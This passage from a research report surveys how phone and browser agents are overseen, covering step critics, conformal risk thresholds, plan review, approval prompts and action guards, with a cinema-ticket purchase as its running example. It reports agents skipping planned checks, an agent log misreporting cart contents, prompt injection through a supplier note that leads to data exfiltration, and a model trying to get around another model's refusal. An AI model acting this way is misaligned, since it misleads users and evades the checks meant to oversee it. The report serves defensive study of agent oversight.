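The paper also describes a critic that is given the screen from after the action as well as before. It agreed with the experts about 90% of the time, so adding the later screen made little difference here. However, this critic judges whether an action had its expected result, while the critic given only the earlier screen judges whether an action is feasible and likely to advance the task.

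Training a critic requires examples of wrong actions, but according to *OS-Oracle* (2025), public collections of screen tasks mostly show experts doing things correctly. *OS-Oracle* therefore studied how agents typically fail and altered correct recordings to imitate those failures.

*GAIA* (2026) criticizes this kind of substitute. Some critics learn from clicks at random places, actions borrowed from other tasks, or recordings that stop too early, but real agents make subtler mistakes. The paper also objects that critics such as GUI-Critic-R1 delay the agent by writing out long reasoning before each verdict.

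*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) analyzes 65 steps that a critic for computer tasks misjudged. In 41.5%, the critic lacked knowledge of how the application worked and so accepted the wrong menu or setting. In 23.1%, it misread the screen or what had happened there, for example by mistaking a later date for an earlier one. In another 18.5%, it overlooked a requirement in the instruction, such as a time range or a numerical target.

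Misread dates and overlooked requirements are the errors that matter most in the cinema purchase. Explicit rules would prevent some of them, because a program that enforces a limit of 40 will reject 41 every time. A critic, however, can check actions even in an app whose developer has declared no rules.

### A limit on harmful actions

Any check that produces a risk score needs a threshold above which it stops the action. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold with conformal risk control, a form of conformal prediction. Conformal prediction methods are statistical methods that use cases with known answers to keep a model's average error on new cases below a chosen limit.

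In CORA, a model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score s between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the action itself. The agent executes the action automatically only if s is at or below a threshold τ. To find τ, the researchers take n steps already labeled as harmful or harmless. For each possible threshold they count H(τ), the number of harmful steps with scores low enough to pass. They then choose the largest τ for which

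(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk budget, the highest average rate of harm the user will accept. With 999 labeled steps and a budget of 5%, for example, at most 49 harmful steps may pass. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next, unseen step is harmful. Even a poor Guardian can meet the budget, but it may have to stop many harmless actions to do so.

When an action scores above the threshold, another model explains the risk and recommends that the agent abort the task, reconsider the action or ask the user to confirm it. In one example, the agent was about to press a one-tap purchase button in an app store, and CORA passed the decision to the user.

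On 1,075 held-out steps, with a budget of 5% for harmful steps that get through, CORA let the agent execute 89.95% of the steps automatically. Harmful steps that got through made up 2.42% of the total.

This guarantee applies only to the average over all steps, including harmless ones such as scrolling. Suppose a purchase takes 20 steps and only the tap on "Pay" can do harm. An agent that made the wrong payment every time would have a harm rate of one step in 20, which is exactly 5% and so within the budget. A user who cares mainly about payments would need a separate budget, calibrated on payment steps alone.

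The guarantee also requires the labeled steps and the new ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they behave as if they were all drawn from one shuffled pool. This assumption can fail when apps are updated, or because each step in a task depends on the one before. Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to labeled steps from the apps that people actually use, but this requires knowing how usage has shifted.

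CORA's results vary widely between tests. On 150 benign tasks that Feng and colleagues wrote themselves, it intervened at only 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, it wrongly flagged 53.92% of the safe recordings. Part of the gap may arise because one flagged step can be enough to flag a whole recording.

### How errors add up over a task

A check that runs before every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it approves 99% of correct steps, and its errors on different steps are independent. It would then approve every step of a correct 20-step task with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one in five such tasks would trigger at least one false alarm.

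If the check cleared 95% of correct steps, only 36% of correct 20-step tasks would run without interruption. For 99% of them to do so, the check could raise at most about one false alarm per 2,000 steps.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A critic that handles an app's menus poorly may wrongly flag several steps of one task and none of the next, so its false alarms would affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts.

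One remedy is to check fewer steps. VeriSafe Agent lets developers place checks only where a change matters, so an app can report a delivery address when the agent submits it rather than after each field. The language model translates the task into rules once, at the start, and the later checks mostly apply those fixed rules. However, an error in the translation lasts for the whole task. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if the rules contain a wrong condition, VeriSafe Agent will block a correct payment on every attempt.

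Running the check several times and taking the majority verdict reduced such errors. On 50 hard cases, this raised accuracy to 96% for the basic variant and 100% for the variant with stored conditions, but it took longer and cost more.

Another option is to check only at commit points. In the cinema purchase, a single check at "Pay" would replace 20 checks that could each raise a false alarm on a correct order. But an agent that had chosen the wrong showing wouldn't be stopped until "Pay" and would have to start again. The harness would also have to recognize every commit point, including an "Agree" button before the seat map.

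### Changes between the check and the tap

Even a correct verdict can be out of date by the time the agent acts, because the screen may have changed since the check. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. GUI agents are prone to it because they are slow. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between looking at the screen and acting, over ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, and cites 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for Android.

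In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built web pages and five real websites. One of the pages resembles the cinema example. The user wants a ticket if the price is at most $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 while the agent is deciding what to do. All ten agents failed this test.

Three of the agents coped with changes in a page's layout because they identify a button by its place in the page's code, not its position on the screen. This did not help when the price next to the button changed but the button stayed the same.

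The researchers propose running a program in the browser that records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the agent is deciding what to do. If the program has recorded any relevant change by the time the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

Jiang and colleagues added this program to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in every case without the program and in none with it. A written warning about page updates made no difference. The program added less than 0.05 seconds per action and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last look and the tap.

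The program can also stop an agent unnecessarily, because many pages change constantly as advertisements refresh. And it can detect only changes that appear on the page. If the cinema's server has a new price but the page still displays the old one, checking the page again will not reveal the difference.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action with a condition, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. For a purchase, this check would be strongest on the cinema's server, which could refuse to charge the card if the total had gone above $40.

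VeriSafe Agent's wrapper has an advantage because it runs inside the app when the tap arrives. Using a separate model to examine a screenshot adds time between the check and the action. SeerGuard takes about 1.7 seconds to assess each action, and the screen can change during that time. A harness that uses both a slow check and a quick second look should do the quick look last.

Cancelling the action and starting again is not always the best response to a change. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways in which timing can make an agent fail:

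- The agent never sees a change that matters, such as a message that disappears too soon.
- It acts on an old screenshot although a newer one is available.
- Its action is correct when it commits to it but wrong by the time the app receives it.
- Its action arrives after the opportunity has passed.

In one experiment, an agent had to click on a moving balloon. When the balloon moved at two pixels per second, the agent's original click succeeded in all 100 trials. Running the model again on a newer screenshot made the click fail in all 100, because the second round of reasoning took too long. At four pixels per second, both methods failed every time. A third method, which kept the decision to click and updated only the coordinates just before the click, succeeded every time at both speeds.

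Running the model again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. For example, after a login code was replaced, an agent that reran its model entered the new code in 98 of 100 trials. Updating only the login code worked in all 100. These quick updates were specific to each task, so a general-purpose agent would need some other way to decide which details to refresh.

An update is also not enough when the change affects the decision itself. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reversed while the agent was thinking, so the intended action was wrong wherever the agent clicked. Similarly, if the total in the cinema app has risen from $38 to $41, the agent should not tap "Pay" at all, whereas if a banner has only pushed the button down the screen, it just needs new coordinates.

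## Reviewing a plan in place of the outcome

Instead of checking each tap, a person can check the whole task before it starts. In plan review, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the user reads the list, edits it if necessary and accepts it before the agent carries out any of them. For the cinema purchase, an agent might propose this plan:

1. Open the cinema's app and choose the Market Street branch.
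2. Choose the film, today's date and the 7 pm showing.
3. Select two adult tickets and two adjacent seats.
4. Check that the total is at most $40.
5. Pay with the stored card.

A user who accepts this plan has examined a description of the purchase, not the purchase. Whether that is good enough depends on four premises:

- The plan names every consequential effect of the task.
- The reviewer notices anything wrong with the plan.
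- The agent follows the plan.
- The world is as the plan assumes when the agent acts.

If all four hold, the outcome will be the one the user accepted, so inspecting it would add nothing. Otherwise, the user may accept a plan and get a result they would have rejected.

### The case for relying on the plan

The user reviews a plan before any harm occurs. If they wanted tomorrow's showing, they can change one word in step 2 before the card is charged. A written plan can also reveal a gap in the instruction. The user never gave a date, so the agent has to pick one, and the plan shows which one it picked.

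A plan is also short. A person can read five lines in a few seconds but needs minutes to check a log of 20 taps and their screenshots. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. One found criticizing every step too slow and switched to writing specifications and a full plan in advance for the agent to follow.

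For some irreversible actions, the user can review only what the agent intends to do, because by the time there is an outcome to examine, it is too late to undo it. Posting a message in a group chat is one example.

This argument from necessity is a reason to review plans, but not evidence that plan review is as reliable as inspecting an outcome. It also doesn't apply to the cinema purchase, where the summary page is better evidence than a plan the agent wrote before opening the app.

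### Effects that the plan leaves out

A list of steps describes what the agent will do, but not what must stay unchanged. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who postpones a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking has to stay the same. A plan can list both changes correctly without mentioning the flight.

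The cinema plan has the same gap. Between steps 3 and 4, the agent could sign the user up for marketing messages, agree to data sharing or replace the default card, and still complete all five steps. The user could add "Change nothing else in my account", but that is a condition on the result rather than a step, so it belongs in what this report calls an end-state contract.

A plan that listed every tap would include the one on "Agree", but it would be about as long as the log and so lose one of the main advantages of a plan. The case for plan review depends on the plan being both short and complete, and for a long task in an unfamiliar app, such a plan may not exist. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem. They often couldn't tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, and when they gave too little, it misread their goals or overlooked constraints.

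An agent may also leave out an effect because it doesn't know about it yet. Coding agents reduce this problem by reading before they plan. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes a tool whose agent may inspect a project's files and run checks while planning, but the only project file it may write to is the plan. A phone agent could similarly open the film list and the seat map first, then write a plan with the actual seats, booking fee and refund terms. But looking around in an app can itself have consequences. If a data-sharing notice blocks the seat map, the agent has to pass a commit point to find out what to put in the plan.

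### What reviewers notice

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice a flawed plan. In the study, 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation, so no real money moved. Three of the six initial plans had a flaw. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, supervise each action, do both or do neither.

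All participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene later. The trust figures are calculated from the paper's scores for how well each person's trust matched the quality of the plan.

| Task | Initial plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
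| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied from plan to plan, while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. He et al. suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible. All had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required.

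Some of this trust was reasonable, though. The researchers counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, but the flawed repayment plan led to the right result 78% of the time. The flaw in the currency plan was also easy to miss. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have looked sensible to anyone who forgot it. The three flawed plans were also all for the tasks that people had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the flaw from that of the task.

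Letting people edit the plans brought little improvement. On the researchers' five-point scale, the average quality of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, but the three correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For the alarm task, the success rate was 95% when people left everything to the agent and 75% when they could edit the plan but not supervise the actions. Across all six tasks, editing made no significant difference to success, but it made the work more mentally demanding. One participant admitted, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

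Software engineers also accept most of the plans they see. HULA, a software development system, requires an engineer to approve a plan of the files to be changed before the agent writes any code. Felder and colleagues report that in deployment, engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated. Whether this reflects good reviewing depends on how many of the plans were sound. If about 82% were, the engineers may have judged them well, but if only half were, they approved many bad ones.

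Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the resulting code or expected to inspect it later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the code line by line. Reviewing the plan quickly and the code carefully is sensible for a developer, but it would be a bad habit when buying a ticket, where accepting the plan is supposed to make later inspection unnecessary.

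### Whether the agent follows the plan

Several of the 17 developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study (the paper cites five) treated the plan as an accurate account of the agent's work. One read the plan and cared about the end result, but not about the steps in between.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so the habit may be more or less common elsewhere. These developers could also run tests on the finished code, which would catch some departures from the plan. The interviews show that developers assume agents follow plans, but not how often agents do.

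In He and colleagues' experiment, 235 (33%) of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended with a wrong result. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In another 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step.

In the trip to Japan, for example, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the instruction. Step 3 of the cinema plan leaves a similar choice open, because many pairs of seats are adjacent and some may cost more. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so current agents would probably fail much less often, but a plan can still leave them choices that the user never reviewed.

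#### Gaps between reasoning and action

A phone agent can take the wrong action even when its reasoning is right. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning that agents wrote before each action with what they then did in *Say One Thing, Do Another?* They call it an execution gap when the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent takes a different one. For example, an agent might write that it should choose the 7 pm showing and then tap 9 pm. They call it a reasoning gap when the agent takes the correct action but its reasoning implies a different one.

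The researchers tested six models on three collections of phone tasks. In 14 of the 18 combinations, execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps. Larger models had fewer gaps in a separate comparison of sizes, but the largest, with 72 billion parameters, still had an execution gap at more than 10% of steps.

This study compares reasoning and action within a single step, not an accepted plan with a whole run. It may also overstate the problem. Another model inferred the action from each piece of reasoning, and because it could see the screen, it may have filled in the correct action where the reasoning was vague. An action also counted as wrong if it didn't match the recorded one, even if it would have worked. Still, if an agent sometimes fails to do what it has just written, a user can't safely assume it will stick to a plan from 20 steps earlier.

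#### How closely coding agents follow instructions

There is newer evidence about whole plans, but it comes from coding. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analyzed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models, including GPT-5 mini. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. The researchers measured compliance with three scores:

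- Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order compliance (POC) is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were planned or occurred. It falls when the agent adds something.

The overall score is PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

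Suppose the five steps of the cinema plan were the phases. An agent that skipped step 4 and did the rest in order would score (0.8 × 0.8 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.86. An agent that completed all five steps but also signed the user up for marketing would score about 0.94. Both scores look high, although the first agent never checked the price and the second did something the user hadn't accepted. The formula gives every phase the same weight, so skipping the most important step lowers the score no more than skipping any other.

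Three of the four models tended to skip reproducing the bug, and two of those three often tried to reproduce it before looking for the relevant code. On a harder set of problems, compliance was 13% lower on average. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates across the models but clearly raised compliance for only one.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easier problems, whose descriptions probably showed where the fault was. Some agents fixed certain bugs only when they had no plan, because the plan had led them to write a faulty test and get stuck on it. Departing from a plan is less risky in coding, where someone can test the result. But if a user has accepted a plan instead of inspecting the outcome, nobody has reviewed what the agent does once it departs from that plan, however sensible the departure.

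An automatic measure of plan-following may not detect this problem. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) contains instructions for a model that judges how closely an agent followed its plan. If the agent had to replan, it can still score well by following the revised plan. That is a fair test of whether the agent follows its plans, but the user accepted only the original one.

### When the world no longer matches the plan

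A plan can fail even if the user reviews it carefully and the agent follows it. The previous section described a gap of several seconds between looking at a screen and acting on it. Plan review can stretch this gap to minutes or hours, especially if the user accepts the plan and then puts the phone away.

Suppose the plan names two adjacent seats in row F for a total of $38. By the time the agent reaches the seat map, the total may have risen to $41. Step 4 covers this case if the agent follows it. If another customer has taken one of the seats, the plan gives no instruction, and the agent has to stop or improvise. It might choose two seats in the front row, or a 7:15 pm showing in another format. The user might have refused either option, even if it cost less than $40.

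Pop-ups are harder to plan for because the user may not know they exist. The app might offer ticket insurance, a membership or a seat upgrade between the seat map and the summary page. Dong and colleagues summarize earlier research in which pop-ups easily distracted phone agents from the user's goal. Telling the agents to watch out for distractions made them more likely to be distracted.

An assumption may also have been false from the start. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The agent had missed the restriction, which was documented deep in another team's wiki. In the cinema purchase, the stored card might already have expired.

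A plan can handle some changes with conditions, such as "If no two adjacent seats are left, stop and ask me". But each condition makes the plan longer, and the user can only add conditions for changes they foresee.

### Four systems for editing plans

Researchers have built several systems that let people work on an agent's plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Magentic-UI, whose agent can use a web browser. The user can edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser at any time, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. Someone buying museum tickets could edit the plan to make the agent prefer the museum's own website to resellers, and would still have to approve the payment. In a study of 12 users, 10 of the 12 completed attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended with a wrong answer, although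 the study didn't isolate the effect of plan editing.

Cocoa treats the plan as a document that the user and the agent share. The user can assign each step to themselves or the agent, inspect intermediate results and edit the plan, even while the work is under way. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, Cocoa's users spent the most time inspecting outputs, so being able to edit the plan did not free them from checking the results.

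Plover, a system that controls desktop programs, lets users revise part of a plan while it keeps the completed steps as a fixed history. It also attaches constraints and visual checks to actions. Yang and colleagues report that Plover's first author intervened in 26 tasks the agent had failed and improved the result in 23. This shows that editing a plan can improve the results of many failed tasks, but the first author had helped build the system, and Yang and colleagues present the result as an upper limit, not as what a typical user would achieve.

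#### Waypoint

Waypoint, a tool that Felder and colleagues built for coding agents, is meant to make weak points in a plan easier to find. Each plan has a section on what is out of scope and a list of what the agent could and couldn't inspect. A label on each important assumption shows whether the agent found evidence in the code, relied on an outside source, intends to test it later or is merely asserting it. Each phase ends with conditions that a test or a person can check. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a condition, then send the plan back or accept it.

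In the main study, 16 developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they didn't know. They used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the plan with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. With Waypoint, they made more requests about how the software should behave (15 versus 7) and about tests and evidence (20 versus 6).

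They also felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but a three-question quiz showed no significant difference in how well they understood the project and the plan. Their greater willingness could therefore be the same misplaced trust that He and colleagues observed, though such a short quiz could easily miss a real improvement in understanding.

Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help. They kept 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, but only 11 of the 18 in ordinary plans. Better review may not fully explain the difference, because Waypoint also instructed the agents to check the conditions and attach evidence as they worked, and the two sets of commitments differed in content.

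In the ordinary plans, six of the seven broken commitments concerned tests, a final check or delivery in small stages. One developer asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement. The agent included this comparison in its plan but never did it, and its code still passed all the researchers' tests. An agent buying cinema tickets could skip step 4 in the same way, and nobody would notice if the total happened to be under $40.

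### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much plan review can achieve. Suppose an agent writes plans for 100 tasks, and ten of the plans would lead to bad outcomes. The other 90 are good, but 5% of them go wrong in execution because the agent departs from the plan or the world has changed. That adds 4.5 failures on average, for a total of 14.5 bad outcomes without review.

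Now suppose a reviewer catches six of the ten bad plans and the user abandons those tasks. Four bad plans still go ahead, and together with the 4.5 execution failures they produce 8.5 bad outcomes. In general, if B of N plans are bad, the reviewer catches a share c of them, and a share e of the good plans fails in execution, the expected number of bad outcomes is

B(1 − c) + (N − B)e

The table shows what happens when these values change.

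| Situation | Bad plans that go ahead | Failures of good plans | Bad outcomes per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Reviewer catches 6 bad plans | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Reviewer catches all 10 bad plans | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reviewer catches 6, but editing spoils 2 good plans | 6 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Reviewer catches 6, and only 1% of good plans fail | 4 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Review prevents about 40% of the bad outcomes in this example. More than half of the remaining ones come from good plans that fail in execution, so even a perfect reviewer would leave 4.5 bad outcomes. Reducing execution failures from 5% to 1% would help almost as much as making the reviewer perfect. It is also probably easier, because software can enforce parts of a plan but can't make a person read carefully.

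If the user corrected the six bad plans instead of abandoning the tasks, 5% of the corrected plans would also fail, adding 0.3 bad outcomes. The calculation also counts all bad outcomes equally, although a wrong ticket with a $3 refund fee is much less serious than a private photo sent to a stranger.

### Making the premises more reliable

A spending limit is useful because it doesn't depend on the plan, the reviewer or the agent. If the harness or the bank refuses any payment above $40, the limit holds even if the plan omits a booking fee, the user overlooks the omission, the agent skips step 4 or the price rises. But it only limits the loss, so a $38 payment for two tickets for the wrong night would still go through. The harness could also confine the agent to the cinema's app, block the account settings and allow only one payment. Such limits partly make up for a plan that doesn't state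 what must stay unchanged.

The harness can also stop the agent when it departs from the plan. If the plan contains exact values, such as a date, a time or a card, the rule-based checks from the previous section could compare the agent's actions with them. This is harder for a step like "choose two adjacent seats", which many taps would satisfy.

Stopping at every departure would also cause many needless interruptions, since some departures in Liu and colleagues' study were harmless or even helpful. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent improvise while it is only looking around, but stop it when a departure would affect what happens at a commit point. Restarting the agent may then work better than correcting it along the way. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent did not get back on track when redirected, so the developer had to stop it, update the prompt and restart.

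When the plan has to change, the user should review it again. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again whenever the scope, assumptions or evidence behind a plan change. If the 7 pm showing sells out and the agent proposes 7:15, the earlier acceptance doesn't cover the new showing. An acceptance could also expire after, say, 15 minutes, so that accepting a plan in the afternoon doesn't authorize a purchase in the evening.

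People who have to confirm these renewed reviews repeatedly may stop reading them. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees said that an agent's repeated requests had trained them to keep pressing Enter. It would help to show only what has changed, for example that the total is now $41 instead of $38.

The reviewer's attention is the hardest of the four to improve. With Waypoint, reviewers made more comments on what mattered, but they took more than twice as long and their understanding didn't measurably improve. Few people would spend 18 minutes reviewing a plan for a routine task such as buying cinema tickets.

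### When a plan can replace the outcome

Reviewing a plan comes closest to reviewing the outcome when the plan contains exactly what will take effect. For example, a plan to send a message might include the recipient and the full text, which the harness then sends unchanged. The user reviews the message itself, much as a developer reviews code before it goes into use. The user can still overlook a mistake, but the agent cannot change the text after the user accepts it.

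Relying on the plan is also reasonable when a mistake would be easy and inexpensive to correct. If the agent is changing the app's language, or buying tickets that the cinema will refund for a $3 fee, inspecting every outcome may take more effort than it saves. With the tickets, somebody still has to notice the mistake before the refund deadline.

Reviewing a plan in place of the outcome is not reasonable when an irreversible action leaves important choices to the agent. "Delete the accounts I no longer use" is a short and clear plan, but it doesn't name the accounts, and the harm depends on which ones the agent selects. The agent should first list the accounts without deleting any, and the user should then review the list.

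Before the agent starts the cinema purchase, the plan can settle the branch, the date and the kind of seats, and a $40 limit can cap the cost. But the summary page will show the actual order, so a person or a program should check it before the agent taps "Pay" rather than rely on the plan alone.

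## Asking for approval at the last step

The usual way to check the summary page before a payment is with an approval prompt, a request for the user's consent to one action just before the agent takes it. The harness holds back the tap on "Pay" until the user answers. Unlike a plan, the prompt covers only one tap, but by the time it appears, the app has set a price, reserved particular seats and named the company that will receive the money.

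### What the prompt should show

"Allow the agent to continue?" is an approval prompt, but it gives the user nothing to judge. For the cinema purchase, the user needs the details of the order and something to compare them with, so it helps to put the original instruction alongside. A useful prompt might contain this table:

| | Instruction | Cinema's summary page |
|---|---|---|
| Film and branch | *M*, no branch given | *M*, Market Street |
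| Showing | 7 pm, no date given | Tomorrow, 7 pm |
| Tickets | Two adults | Two adults, seats F7 and F8 |
| Total with fees | At most $40 | $38 |
| Card | Stored card | Stored card |
| Refunds | Not mentioned | $3 fee, until two hours before the film |
| Other changes | None requested | Marketing emails switched on |

A user who meant today's showing can see the mistake in the second row. The refund terms show how much an unnoticed mistake would cost. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

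Some consequences depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Misled by instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies individual invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. In the cinema's app, the agent might accept a free membership trial on the way to the seat map, and the payment might then start a monthly subscription.

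Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. They split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different kind of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| Content of the prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
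| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this benefit is less certain because the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short description, and they refused slightly more of the legitimate actions.

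Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They had only 12 decisions to make, and half of the actions were unsafe. People who approve harmless purchases every week would probably be less alert.

### Where the text should come from

If an agent mistakes tomorrow's showing for today's, its summary in the approval request will probably repeat the mistake. The user would then approve an order for "today, 7 pm" while the app sold tickets for tomorrow. The request should therefore show the order details from the app's screen, either as a cropped screenshot or as text the harness copies from the accessibility tree.

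People rely on agents' accounts of their work. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant tried to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem with a separate recorder that captures the agent's tool calls and their effects without using the agent's description. If the record is incomplete, the system marks the result as unknown instead of treating the action as safe. An approval prompt for a cinema order could likewise mark missing information with a line such as "Refund terms: not shown on this page". The app's screen is better evidence of the order than the agent's paraphrase, although it can also be misleading or leave out a charge.

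Like approval of a plan, this approval should apply only to the details the user saw. Hossain and colleagues' system ties each approval to the exact details reviewed, so a changed price would require a new approval.

### When current products ask

In its guide for developers, OpenAI sorts risky actions into three levels:

- The user takes over for the last step of changing a password, or to get past a browser's security warning.
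- The agent asks immediately before actions such as paying, sending a message, deleting data or installing software.
- The agent may rely on permission in the original instruction to log in to a site, upload a file or pass an age check, for example.

The agent may combine several risky actions in one approval request if they are imminent and well defined, but it should not include vague future steps. Only the user's own instructions count as permission, so a web page that displays "The user has approved this payment" does not authorize the payment. These are recommendations, and developers can write their own confirmation policies to suit their tolerance for risk, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

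The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for Anthropic's browser agent, Claude. In manual mode, the user approves a plan or individual actions, depending on the version. In automatic mode, Claude reviews its own actions for safety and asks for approval only when needed. In the third mode, it skips approvals. Some rules apply in every mode, as the table shows.

| Action | OpenAI's advice to developers | Anthropic's rule for Claude in Chrome |
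|---|---|---|
| Paying | Ask immediately before | Forbidden, so the user has to pay |
| Sending a message | Ask immediately before | No separate rule, so it depends on the mode |
| Deleting data | Ask immediately before | Permanent deletion forbidden |
| Typing sensitive data into a site | Ask, unless the user has approved that specific use | Always ask |
| Granting access to an account | Ask immediately before | Always ask |

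Under Anthropic's rules, Claude could fill the cart at the cinema's website but not tap "Pay". Google's phone agent also left payment to the user in the trials described earlier. When the user taps "Pay", the agent doesn't need a separate approval prompt, but the user still has to read the summary page.

There is some evidence that confirmation rules reduce unwanted purchases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace apps with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Giving a model the confirmation policy lowered the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The tests were designed to provoke such transactions, and the figures don't show how often the models asked for approval. An agent that asked before every click might do just as well on this measure but be too tedious to use.

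### Action guards

A confirmation policy written into a model's instructions works only if the model follows it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and OpenAI includes the results in the system card. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, Astra's reasoning identified the messages as automated.

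An action guard is a part of the harness that holds back a proposed action until the user approves it. Magentic-UI, the browser agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, has guards for irreversible actions. Its developers mark each type of action as always, never or possibly needing approval. For types that possibly need approval, a language model judges whether each action needs it. Clicks belong in this group because one click may open a menu and another may pay for tickets.

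The guard can stop an agent that would otherwise act without asking for approval. But like VeriSafe Agent's strict test, it fails if a model doesn't classify "Pay" as a risky action. Fixed rules for known payment buttons would be safer here too.

If the user refuses an action, the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means in that case. Suppose the user refuses to pay $41 in the cinema's app, and the agent finds the same seats on a reseller's website. The agent has complied with the refusal of that one tap, but it may still be going against the user's reason for refusing.

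OpenAI tested a related situation in which a second model, rather than a person, had just refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by attempting a very similar action, while Astra never did. An approval prompt could make a refusal less ambiguous by offering separate choices such as "Find cheaper seats" and "Stop the task".

### How many prompts a rule produces

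Requiring approval for more actions can catch more harmful ones, but it also interrupts more harmless ones. Waghmare and Sufi estimated this trade-off by applying several approval rules to recorded runs of tool-using agents. Nobody had tried to mislead the agent in 1,209 of the runs, and in another 949 the researchers who built the tests had planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of those 949 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the successes to a particular action.

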